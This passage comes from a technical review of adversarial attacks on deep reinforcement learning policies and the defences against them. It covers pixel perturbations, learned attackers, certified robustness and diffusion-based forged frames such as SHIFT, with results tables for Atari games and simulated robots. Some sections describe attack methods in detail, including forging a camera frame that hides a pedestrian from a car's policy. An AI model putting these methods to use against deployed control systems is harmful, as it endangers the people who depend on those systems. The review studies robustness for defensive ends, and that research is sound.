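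Huang and colleagues attacked a wider range of policies, trained with DQN, TRPO or A3C to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. TRPO and A3C learn action probabilities directly. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. In many cases a budget of 0.001 cut the score by half or more, and DQN policies were the most vulnerable.

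A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the altered frame to 8 bits restores the original. An attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the computer after the camera had digitised the scene. The result is better evidence of how sensitive these networks are than of a practical threat.

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the sum of all the pixel changes instead of the largest one. Their policies receive the last four frames together, or 28,224 values, so at ε = 0.001 the changes can total about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. This version did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the best perturbation was a fake ball below the real one. The choice of limit can therefore determine whether the same gradient produces faint grain or an object.

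Some of the attacks worked without access to the victim's network. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and used them against another that had learned the same game. The attack was weaker when the policies differed only in their random starting weights, and weaker still when they also differed in training algorithm, but it still lowered the score significantly in most games. When the limit was on the sum of the pixel changes, transfer between algorithms was nearly as effective as full access. This is probably because every policy that has learned Pong interprets a fake ball in the same way, while the effect of grain depends on the particular network.

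### Choosing when to strike

These first attacks altered every frame, although most frames in a game hardly matter. Kos and Song found that perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm. But computing a perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. They then perturbed frames only when the victim's estimate of its future reward was high. This attack did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, though it altered about 120 frames per game compared with 125.

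Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, timed their attack by the victim's strength of preference:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

In Pong, this gap is small while the ball is far away and large when the paddle must move at once. The attacker attacked only when the gap, c(s), exceeded a threshold, and pushed the victim towards its least preferred action. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the frames reduced the victim's reward as much as attacking all of them.

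They also tried to lead the victim to a chosen state. Their attacker trained a model to predict future frames, sampled 2,000 action sequences and refined the best ones into a plan. It then altered the current frame so that the victim took the first planned action, and planned again from wherever the victim ended up. In three of the five games, the victim reached targets up to 40 steps away more than 70% of the time. The attack was weaker in the other two games, which had many randomly moving enemies, because the prediction model was less accurate there. The targets were states that random actions had reached, so the experiment shows that an attacker can steer the victim, but not that it can steer the victim towards disaster.

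Several of these attacks would be hard to carry out in real time. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy receiving four frames together keeps the three older ones in memory, where an outside attacker cannot edit them. They computed one perturbation in advance and added it to every frame. To find it, they recorded the victim playing one game, kept the frames in which the choice of action mattered most, and went through them repeatedly. Whenever the current perturbation failed to change the action on a frame, they added the smallest extra change that did, then reduced the total to stay within the size limit.

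At a budget of 0.01, the perturbation could reduce a victim's score by up to 100%. Melamed and colleagues later proved that simple networks can behave this way. Adding the stored perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds per frame, compared with about 1.8 milliseconds for earlier attacks. Both are easily fast enough for 60 frames per second, so the stored perturbation's larger advantage is probably that the attacker doesn't have to edit the victim's memory.

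### The state-adversarial decision process

None of these attacks is guaranteed to be the worst possible. To define the worst case, Zhang and colleagues combined the ordinary decision process with the false-state function ν and its permitted set B(s), and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. For a fixed policy π, the victim's expected reward under the strongest attacker satisfies

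V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here ŝ is the false state that the attacker shows. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any starting guess converges to the true worst-case value. The attacker's problem is therefore an ordinary decision process in which each action is a false observation and the reward is the victim's loss. Standard reinforcement learning can solve it, at least approximately.

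Blocking the victim's best action at every step can be a poor strategy for an attacker. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) gives a grid-world example in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes share a stretch. An attacker who always disrupts the best move keeps the victim off that stretch, which also keeps it from reaching the worst outcome.

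Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained such an attacker on simulated robots. A four-legged robot that normally scored 5,687 scored 268 under the strongest earlier attack and −872 under the learned attacker, because it walked backwards. The learned attacker needed no access to the victim's network, only to the results of its attacks. However, these robots observe 11 to 111 numbers, such as joint angles, rather than images.

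With images, the attacker's "action" would be an entire picture of thousands of values. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, made the problem smaller by splitting it in two. A learned "director" chooses how the victim's action probabilities should change, which takes at most 18 numbers in an Atari game. An "actor" that needs no training then uses the victim's gradients to find the pixel changes that move the probabilities furthest in that direction. They proved that this method can in theory still produce a worst-case attack, because some worst-case attack always moves the probabilities as far as the perturbation budget allows. Qiaoben and colleagues instead first trained a policy to play the game as badly as possible, then perturbed frames so that the victim imitated it.

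An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best in every state and never needs to randomise. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither property is guaranteed when an attacker controls the observations. Their counterexample is the three-state toy problem, where an attack cuts the value of the normally optimal policy from 100 to 0, while random play keeps a value of 50 under the same attack.

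In that toy problem the attacker may report any state as any other, so every false observation is a valid state. False observations are also valid states in a grid world from the 2021 paper, where the attacker shifts the victim's reported position by one square. The victim uses an exact table of values rather than a neural network, yet the attack repeatedly drives it into a trap. A policy that remembered past observations almost cancelled the attack's effect. The theory therefore covers forged but realistic observations as well as noise. The image experiments restricted the attacker to noise by setting B(s) to a small ball around the true frame.

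Zhang and colleagues also derived a bound that most later defences build on:

largest loss of value ≤ α · D,  α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

D is the largest change, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any permitted perturbation makes to the policy's action probabilities in any state. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is about 19,800, but an attacker can remove at most 200 in reward. The bound αD is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.01. It gives a reason to keep the policy's output steady under perturbation, but it rarely predicts how much reward an attack will remove.

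### Penalties for changing the action

SA-DQN, the DQN version of this defence, adds a penalty to the training loss for each sampled state s:

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value on the true frame, and c is a small positive margin. The penalty stops falling once the Q-value of a* exceeds that of every other action by at least c on every permitted frame. The bound covers all states, but the penalty is applied only to states the policy visits in training.

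The ball contains too many frames to check individually, so Zhang and colleagues either searched for a bad frame with repeated gradient steps or used convex relaxation. Convex relaxation replaces each non-linear unit of the network with simple upper and lower limits, which together give limits on the output for the whole ball. If those limits guarantee that a* still ranks highest, no permitted perturbation can change the action.

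The table shows scores under an attack of ten gradient steps with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level. Without a defence, DQN's score fell from 21 to −21, the worst possible, in Pong and from 34 to 0 in Freeway.

| Game | DQN trained on attacked frames: no attack / attack | SA-DQN with convex relaxation: no attack / attack | Share of SA-DQN's actions proved unchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
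| Pong | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 25.4 / 0.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 / 14 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

Simply training on attacked frames did not work as a defence. Kos and Song had reported that retraining made their Pong policy more resilient, but they tested it only against single-step attacks and warned that stronger ones might still succeed. SA-DQN lost almost nothing under attack, though the defence lowered its Freeway score by four points even when there was no attack. In RoadRunner, the attack did no damage, although the proof covered fewer than half of the actions. Either the bounds from convex relaxation are too loose to prove more, or a better attack exists.

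A steady policy can still be a dangerous one. If a robot's route home passes close to a bomb, a single wrong step can destroy it, however rarely its network errs. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give this example and propose WocaR, which also teaches the policy to avoid such places. It trains a second estimate of future reward:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ]

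A(s′) contains every action that some permitted perturbation of the next state could make the policy choose. Suppose the best action at s′ is worth 10 and another is worth −100. Then s′ counts as −100 if a perturbation within the budget can cause the second action, and as 10 otherwise. In the first case, the policy learns to avoid s′. Training optimises the policy for both this worst-case estimate and the ordinary one, and applies a stronger smoothness penalty in states where the choice of action matters most. Because A(s′) depends on the budget, it leaves out any action that only a forged image outside the budget could cause.

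*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) introduced a third method, CAR-DQN, which assumes that a small perturbation almost never changes which action is best. If that is true, the policy that is optimal without attacks is also the most robust one, and the conflict in the toy problem disappears. Attacks then succeed only because the network's Q-values are inaccurate. Ordinary training reduces the average error, which can leave large errors on the few inputs that attackers look for. CAR-DQN is designed to reduce the largest error within the ball instead.

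The assumption is reasonable when pixels can change by only one brightness level, because a change that small cannot hide the ball in Pong, but it fails once the allowed change is large enough to erase the ball. Under the one-level limit, CAR-DQN did better than SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN in RoadRunner, with and without an attack, and matched them in the other three games. CAR-DQN took about 14 hours to train, compared with 27 for SA-DQN and 20 for WocaR-DQN.

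CAR-DQN trains on a substitute for the largest error, which it cannot compute exactly because the environment responds only to true states, not perturbed ones. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the method to policies that output action probabilities and bounds the gap between the substitute and the true error. The bounds imply that the true error can stay large even when the substitute is close to zero, which may explain some of the instability in robust training.

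### Training against a learned attacker

A defender can also train the policy against the strongest attacker available, instead of penalising unsteady outputs. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues alternated between improving the attacker with the policy fixed and improving the policy with the attacker fixed. They also gave some policies a memory, because under attack a single observation no longer reveals the true state. The table gives scores for two simulated robots with an attack budget of 0.15 on normalised sensor readings. "Worst attack" is the lowest score under six types of attack.

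| Training | HalfCheetah: no attack | HalfCheetah: worst attack | Ant: no attack | Ant: worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned attacker | 5,417 | 2,170 | 4,894 | 33 |
| Learned attacker, memory and smoothness penalty | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The smoothness penalty protected HalfCheetah under attack but halved its score without one. Training against the learned attacker alone barely helped Ant, which has 111 sensor readings compared with HalfCheetah's 17. Combining the two defences worked best under attack on both robots, which supports the view of Zhang and colleagues that a network's oversensitivity and a policy's risky behaviour are separate weaknesses.

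This defence assumes that the attacker in deployment will resemble the one in training, including in strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption about strength on HalfCheetah. Policies trained against one fixed attack strength resisted that strength well but did much worse against noticeably weaker or stronger attacks. Policies trained against randomly chosen strengths resisted a wider range.

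The best results came from adjusting the attack to the situation. In open ground, for example, a robot can recover from badly corrupted observations, but on a narrow bridge the same corruption makes the task impossible, and the robot learns nothing from failing. The attacker therefore limits the corruption at each step so that the policy can still earn a set share of the difference between worst-case and normal reward. A share of 0.6 gave the most robust policies. The experiment used three training runs per setting. It tested sensor readings, so whether the result carries over to images is unknown.

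### A certificate for one decision

Defenders use convex relaxation to prove properties of the network itself, but randomised smoothing, which came from image classification, to prove properties of a noisy version of it. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the observation, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the policy on all of them and takes the most common action.

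An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Suppose a fraction p_A of the copies originally led to the winning action. The shift does the most harm if those copies fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, much as the errors in the spheres theorem do the least harm when they form a single cap. In that worst case, a shift of length r leaves the winning action with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The runner-up, which started with a share of p_B, can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two are equal at

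r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

and the action cannot change within that Euclidean distance, called the certified radius.

Suppose a car's policy brakes for a pedestrian in 90% of the noisy copies and drives on in the other 10%, with σ = 0.25. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the certified radius is 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32, so no perturbation smaller than 0.32 can stop the smoothed policy from braking. Shifting every pixel of an 84 × 84 image by one brightness level is a perturbation of about 0.33, just outside this radius.

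Now suppose the attacker erases the pedestrian, who covers 10 × 10 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 at each pixel. The Euclidean size of this change is √(100 × 0.5²) = 5, more than 15 times the certified radius, so the certificate remains true but does not cover it. A guarantee for changes of up to 15/255 (about 0.06) per pixel would not cover it either.

With the same 90% share, certifying a radius of 5 would require noise of σ = 3.9, almost four times the full range from black to white, and the policy could hardly recognise anything through it. Even a perfect method could not usefully certify that distance around the original image, because the certificate would guarantee the same action with and without the pedestrian, and the car would have to brake at that crossing even when it was empty. Smoothness penalties, which make a policy ignore small changes, have the same limit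 because they cannot extend to changes that should alter its behaviour.

### A bound on the reward of a whole episode

A certificate for one decision does not directly protect a whole episode, because changing one action changes the observations that follow. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues thought a guarantee on total reward was impossible for most tasks, except those like Pong, where they could prove that no action would change. Liang and colleagues report that, by 2022, two groups had extended randomised smoothing to policies.

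One form of the result treats all the observations in an episode as a single long input. The policy adds fresh noise to every frame, and the attacker has one budget B for the whole episode:

√( ‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖² ) ≤ B

If the smoothed policy reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

This holds even if the attacker chooses each perturbation after seeing what the victim has done so far. The formula does not depend on how the environment works, which avoids the difficulty that Zhang and colleagues identified.

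The guarantee covers only attacks with a very small budget. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed probability falls to one half at B = 0.32. Spread evenly over 1,000 frames of 84 × 84 pixels, this budget allows a change of about 0.03 of a brightness level per pixel. Even concentrated on one frame, it would be too small to erase the pedestrian.

### Denoisers

Smoothing and penalties make a policy tolerate a corrupted observation, while a denoiser is meant to repair the observation before the policy acts. Recent denoisers use diffusion models, which are trained on clean observations with increasing amounts of random noise added and learn to remove the noise a little at a time. The defender treats the attacked observation as partly noised and runs the removal steps on it. If the attack has pushed the observation off the manifold of clean observations, these steps approximately project it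 back.

The diffusion model-based predictor (DMBP) also uses history. It reconstructs the current state from the corrupted observation, its own recent reconstructions and the actions the policy took. A false observation that does not follow from those actions should therefore have less influence. Errors can build up because each reconstruction feeds into the next, so the training objective is designed to limit this over several steps.

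DP-DQN combines a diffusion denoiser with a cautious rule for choosing actions. It keeps a set of states that could be the true one and picks the action whose lowest Q-value across that set is highest. For example, if driving on has a Q-value of 1 when the crossing is empty and −100 when a pedestrian is on it, while braking has a Q-value of 0 either way, the policy brakes if any candidate state contains a pedestrian and otherwise drives on.

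Both methods assume that the true observation can be recovered from the corrupted one and that it resembles the model's training data. Grainy noise allows this recovery. A convincing fake image of an empty crossing may not, because it already looks clean and leaves the denoiser nothing to remove. DP-DQN may then have no candidate observation with a pedestrian in it, although earlier frames can still expose the forgery if they contradict it. If a scene is real but rare, a denoiser whose training data contained nothing like it may change the correct observation into a more common one.

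### Agents with learned world models

Most of the victims discussed so far choose an action from the latest frame or the last few. DreamerV3 instead learns a model of how its environment changes and keeps an internal summary of everything it has observed, updating it with each new frame. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of agent harder to disturb, because the summary dilutes noise that varies from frame to frame. They used a perturbation budget of 24/255 because much smaller ones barely affected the agent, whereas an undefended DQN had lost every point in Pong at 1/255.

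Their own attack works in two stages. Before the game, the attacker computes perturbations for 600 frames that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, and extracts the 32 patterns that best represent them. During the game, the attacker searches only among mixtures of those patterns and changes the mixture gradually from frame to frame, so that the disturbance builds up in the agent's summary.

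The attack lowered the reward on a simulated walking task from 952 to 704. The strongest of five earlier attacks, a fixed perturbation like that of Tekgul and colleagues, lowered it to 731. The director-and-actor attack of Sun, Zheng and colleagues lowered it to 787. The gap was wider in Pong, where the new attack cut the score from 21 to 3 and the best earlier attack cut it to 7. Replacing the 32 patterns with random ones shrank the drop in reward on the walking task from 26% to 7%, so the choice of patterns accounts for most of the effect.

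These scores come from five episodes per attack. The attacker has full access to the agent's network and alters the frames noticeably, with structural similarity (SSIM) scores of 0.71 on the walking task and 0.57 in Pong. DreamerV3 kept three quarters of its reward on the walking task despite this heavy noise, which suggests that memory helps. However, the attacks differed from those used on the earlier victims, and DreamerV3 had not been trained to resist them.

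Tekgul and colleagues found that SA-DQN's type of penalty becomes less effective as a defence at perturbation budgets of 0.05 and above. Nearly all the strong results for defended image policies come from budgets of a few brightness levels at most.

### Local sensitivity under full access

In these experiments, each altered frame can be compared with the true frame from the same moment of the same game. If the policy acts differently on the two, the perturbation is the only possible cause. The experiments are therefore a precise test of local sensitivity, which is how much a policy's behaviour can change within a small distance of a true observation. When the attacker acts in the world instead, there is no matching unaltered frame, so it is harder to tell whether the victim failed because the observation misled it or because the attacker made the task more difficult.

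The precision of these experiments depends on access that few real attackers have. Most of the simulated attackers could alter every frame, and many also knew the victim's weights. If a policy still scores highly under such an attack, that is good evidence that weaker pixel attackers will fail too, as long as the tested attack was close to the worst possible.

The tests cover only the surroundings of states that the victim reaches in its own games or that the perturbations lead it into. They do not search the other valid states that another driver might lead the car into. Even in one of those states, a certificate would not show that the policy's action is right, because it only compares that action with the policy's actions on nearby images. If another driver creates a scene in which the policy fails to brake, a valid certificate there guarantees only that the policy would also fail to brake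 on slightly altered copies of the scene.

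## Experiments with realistic but false images

A perturbation budget keeps the false frame close to the true one, so a policy that ignores small changes can resist the attack. Some researchers dropped the budget, or treated it as secondary, and instead required the false frame to look like an ordinary one. Their attackers still edit the sensor feed, so the victim never observes the true state directly. The researchers accept very different images as "natural", including a slightly tilted picture, a few altered pixels around the ball, and a complete forgery of the next frame.

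### Changes made without consulting the policy

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether an attacker needs to know anything about the victim. The attacks made simple changes to Atari frames, such as adjusting the brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, or tilting the perspective. Each attack applies the same change to every frame, so the attacker does not need access to the victim's network or have to optimise anything during the game. For comparison, Korkmaz ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest pixel change that alters the victim's chosen action.

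The measure of damage is

(score without attack − score under attack) / (score without attack − lowest possible score)

so 100% means that the victim did as badly as the game allows. The perceptual distance is LPIPS, which compares the activity that two images produce inside an image-recognition network. It tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do, and it is zero for identical images. Each cell gives the damage and then the perceptual distance, averaged over ten runs.

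| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised pixel attack | 98% / 0.066 | 45% / 0.262 | 100% / 0.613 | 93% / 0.271 | 57% / 0.134 |
| Brightness and contrast | 97% / 0.031 | 91% / 0.011 | 100% / 0.219 | 95% / 0.215 | 66% / 0.105 |
| Blur | 98% / 0.167 | 64% / 0.071 | 100% / 0.035 | 95% / 0.144 | 59% / 0.201 |
| Rotation | 100% / 0.052 | 64% / 0.028 | 99% / 0.102 | 94% / 0.042 | 58% / 0.102 |
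| Perspective | 100% / 0.040 | 87% / 0.012 | 100% / 0.014 | 97% / 0.042 | 62% / 0.044 |

Tilting the perspective moved the corners of the image by one to three pixels. In all five games, it did at least as much damage as the optimised attack, at a smaller perceptual distance. The ranking in JamesBond and TimePilot is uncertain because some standard errors exceed 20 percentage points, but it is clear overall that these policies fail under many changes that were not tailored to them.

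The strength of each change varies by game. For example, the rotation is 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 5 degrees in TimePilot. If Korkmaz picked these values by watching the scores, the attack did use information about the policy, though only from those scores. Some of the settings are severe. In Riverraid, the contrast change multiplies each brightness level by 2.4 and then subtracts 275, which turns every level below 115 out of 255 black if negative values are clipped.

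The perceptual comparison depends on which pixel attack is used. In Freeway, Sun and colleagues measured a perceptual distance of 0.0018 for gradient noise of one brightness level and 0.035 for a rotation of one degree. Zhang and colleagues found that noise that faint is enough to reduce an undefended Freeway policy's score to zero. So at least in Freeway, a good pixel attack is much harder to notice than a small rotation.

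### Policies trained to resist noise

Korkmaz then applied the same changes to policies trained with either of two defences against pixel perturbations. One was SA-DDQN, a close variant of SA-DQN with the same smoothness penalty. The other, RADIAL, computes upper and lower limits on the Q-values over the ball of permitted frames and penalises overlap between the ranges for good and bad actions.

With the settings from the first experiment, nearly every policy collapsed, defended or not, so most of these results don't show which training method is more robust. The clearest exception is blur, which did 98% damage to the ordinary BankHeist policy but only 0.3% to the defended SA-DDQN policy. The evidence that adversarial training makes policies more vulnerable comes from a further test with weaker changes, in which adding between 3.1 and 20 brightness levels to every pixel had a negligible effect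 on an ordinary policy but almost completely destroyed the performance of an adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* also reports that adversarially trained Atari policies are more sensitive than ordinary ones to changes ranging from brightness to rotation.

SA-DDQN's guarantee covers changes of one level, so a brightness shift of 3.1 levels doesn't contradict it. It is still surprising that a slightly brighter screen disrupts a policy trained to ignore small changes. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) offers a likely reason. The study computed the smallest pixel change that altered each policy's action in three Atari games, then split these changes into spatial frequencies. A high-frequency change varies sharply from pixel to pixel, like grain, while a low-frequency one varies slowly across the image,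 like a change in lighting. For adversarially trained policies, the smallest effective changes had moved towards the low frequencies. The training had apparently made the policies less sensitive to grain and more sensitive to changes such as lighting.

The same study blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how much the resulting choice of action reduced estimated future reward. To measure how widely the sensitivity was spread across pixels, it divided the sum of these losses by their Euclidean norm. If k pixels mattered equally and the rest not at all, the ratio would be √k. In Pong, the ratio was 49.8 for the ordinary policy, equivalent to about 2,480 equally important pixels, and 1.95 for the adversarially trained policy, equivalent to about four. The ratio was also lower after adversarial training in the other three games tested. A policy that depends on so few pixels could be easy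 to fool by forging just those pixels, though this measurement alone cannot establish that.

Sun and colleagues repeated four of the changes on their own policies and got results more favourable to the defence. In Pong, SA-DQN did as well as an undefended DQN or better under all four. When the brightness and contrast changed, it scored 11 and the undefended DQN scored −21. In Freeway, SA-DQN did better under brightness changes and blurring but worse under a one-degree rotation (21 against 26.6) and a one-pixel shift (24 against 26). Adversarial training on noise gives no general protection against these changes, and whether it does harm depends on the game, the change and its strength.

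### Do transformed frames show valid states?

Sun and colleagues object that rotated and shifted frames often lie outside the set of valid states. The Pong program always draws its table upright, so no sequence of moves leads to a tilted one. They add that these changes keep the information needed to work out the correct action. After a rotation, for example, the ball is still the same distance from each paddle.

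If so, a denoiser should be able to repair the damage. They tested this with DMBP, the diffusion denoiser that also uses recent history, trained only on clean frames. The table gives Pong scores, where 21 is perfect.

| Change | Undefended DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

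DMBP also withstood a three-degree rotation, scoring 20, once its diffusion model had been trained on randomly rotated and shifted frames. This result assumes the defender knows what kind of change to expect.

The objection is sound for Atari, where the camera is part of the program. It is weaker for a robot, because a knock can tilt a real camera by a degree and the sun can brighten a real scene, and the resulting images are natural observations in the strict sense. Korkmaz's tests are therefore useful mainly as evidence about reliability rather than forgery, since a policy that collapses under a small tilt will sooner or later encounter one without any attacker.

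### Small edits in the right place

*Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and Sun, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network to make the false frames. The network's generator produces images while its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The attack encodes the current frame as a short latent code, adds a perturbation to the code, and decodes the result into a new frame, which the victim acts on. The attacker learns by trial and error over 800,000 steps, with the victim's reward counted against it.

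The generator's training objective has three further terms. The first rewards frames on which the victim takes its least preferred action, the second keeps the latent codes close to a standard normal distribution, and the third keeps the total pixel change small. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but must know which action the victim ranks lowest in each frame. A deployed system that revealed only its chosen action would not provide this information.

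The attack cut the victim's average score from 346 to 38 in Breakout, from 20.6 to −12.1 in Pong and from 3,260 to 1,767 in Chopper Command. Attacks computed on a substitute policy and transferred to the victim did slightly less damage in Breakout and Chopper Command, where the best of them left scores of 44 and 1,890. They hardly worked in Pong. An attacker with full access to the victim's network could lower the Chopper Command score much further, to 250.

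"Natural" has a narrow meaning in this work. The edits are sparse and fall on objects that matter, such as the ball and paddle in Breakout, whereas gradient noise covers the whole frame. But the edits are tiny, with an average change per pixel in Pong of about 0.00016 of the brightness range. Over an 84 × 84 frame that adds up to 1.1, about the same as turning one pixel from black to white, which is too little to add or remove a sizeable object. Yu and Sun supported the claim of naturalness with pixel distances and pictures of the edits, but did not test whether the altered frames correspond to states the game can reach.

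The ablations also show a tradeoff between realism and damage. Removing the discriminator made the attack more damaging in Pong, Space Invaders and MsPacman, but the pixel changes grew, in Pong to about 19 times their previous size. In Pong, the attack also needed all three extra terms. Removing any one of them left the victim with a score of about 20, close to its score without an attack.

### How SHIFT forges a frame

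Sun and colleagues designed their attack, SHIFT, to change the content of the scene itself. It uses a diffusion model to generate a complete new frame from random noise, and three components control what the frame shows.

The first is history. Before the attack, the researchers train the diffusion model on games played by a competent policy, which need not be the victim. The model learns to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. During training the history is missing in a random tenth of cases, so the model also learns what frames look like in general. At each denoising step the attack blends the two predictions of the noise to be removed:

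noise = Γ · (prediction given the history) + (1 − Γ) · (prediction without it)

With these predictions alone, the model would produce roughly the true next frame, and the victim would play normally.

The second component is the victim's own value function. Write s for the true state and ŝ for the attack's current guess at the finished picture. The victim would respond to ŝ with the action π(ŝ), and the true worth of that action is

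Q( s, π(ŝ) )

The attack computes how each pixel of ŝ affects this quantity and adjusts the unfinished picture to lower the quantity. The formula includes the true state s because the same action can be harmless in one state and disastrous in another, so the attacker needs to know s to tell which mistake to induce.

The third component is a realism penalty. Changing the image to induce a bad action can make it look unrealistic, so after each step the attack also reduces the autoencoder error, which is used as a proxy for distance from the valid states. The procedure takes five denoising steps.

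Sun and colleagues call SHIFT "policy-agnostic" because one diffusion model per environment can be used against every victim. Forging an image still requires the victim's policy and value function, and they set the guidance strength by hand for each environment and sometimes for each defence. Their proof that the history and value guidance can be combined uses the logarithm of the Q-value, which is undefined when the Q-value is negative, as happens when a Pong player is losing. Their algorithm omits the logarithm. The proof is therefore better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee about it.

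### Three properties and a claimed trade-off

Besides semantic change, which depends on the nearest valid state, Sun and colleagues define two properties that concern time. A false frame is historically aligned if a valid state nearest to it could have come next, with some probability above zero, given the last k frames that the victim observed. The observations are trajectory faithful if they have stayed close to the truth over those k frames:

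‖o₁ − s₁‖₂ + … + ‖oₖ − sₖ‖₂ ≤ threshold

where oᵢ is what the victim observed and sᵢ the true state. Alignment can be checked, at least in principle, by a victim who has only its own observations, while checking faithfulness takes some knowledge of the true states. "Faithful" is a generous word here. Because the distance covers the whole image, a frame can omit a pedestrian and still count as faithful if everything else is right.

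SHIFT has two variants, which differ in the history they feed to the diffusion model. SHIFT-O uses the true history. At a crossing, it produces an image of the real street without the pedestrian. In Freeway, it inserts an extra car so that the player's figure waits unnecessarily. SHIFT-I uses the false history that the victim has already observed, so its new images continue from the earlier false ones. It can show the driver that the car has passed the crossing when the crossing is still ahead.

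According to Sun and colleagues, existing attacks face a "trilemma" and achieve at most two of the three properties. Faint noise is aligned and faithful but does not change the semantics. SHIFT-O changes the semantics and stays faithful, but it breaks the alignment when an object vanishes between two frames. SHIFT-I changes the semantics and remains aligned with the victim's earlier observations, but it drifts far from the truth, so a single true frame would reveal the attack.

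This describes the attacks that Sun and colleagues compared. They leave open whether a better one exists, and the definitions don't seem to rule it out. Suppose SHIFT-O's attacker began hiding the pedestrian before they came into view. No object would ever vanish, an empty crossing would be a possible continuation of the earlier frames, and each frame would be as faithful as the ones Sun and colleagues already accept. This attack would have all three properties, at least until the car hit the pedestrian. The practical difficulty is that the attacker would have to know in advance whom to hide.

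### Results in Freeway

The most detailed comparison uses Freeway and DP-DQN, the defence that combines a diffusion denoiser with a cautious choice of action. A DQN with no defence scores 34.1 when it is not attacked. "Actions changed" is the share of steps on which the victim took a different action than it would have taken on the true frame.

| Attack on DP-DQN | Score | Actions changed | Autoencoder error | Perceptual distance |
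|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.0018 |
| Gradient noise, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 0.1669 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.0351 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 9.32 | 0.0741 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.0175 |

The score of 34.1 is a misleading baseline for DP-DQN, because the defence itself lowers the reward somewhat. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists DP-DQN's unattacked Freeway score as 28.8, a figure taken from the paper that introduced the defence. Compared with 28.8, even the heavier gradient noise did not reduce the reward, while SHIFT-O reduced it by about 24% and SHIFT-I by about 63%.

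SHIFT-O did more harm than the rotation although it changed fewer actions. The value guidance probably explains this, since it steers the attack toward the most harmful mistakes. A rotation causes errors indiscriminately, and many of them are harmless.

Sun and colleagues write that SHIFT can break all known defences and lower rewards in various environments by more than 50%. Their Freeway results only partly support this. The next table gives the scores when the attack alters every frame, with the loss relative to 34.1 in brackets.

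| Victim in Freeway | SHIFT-O | SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | 1.2 (96%) | 12.2 (64%) |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 (43%) | 19.4 (43%) |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 (41%) | 20.2 (41%) |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 (70%) | 15.0 (56%) |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 (36%) | 10.6 (69%) |
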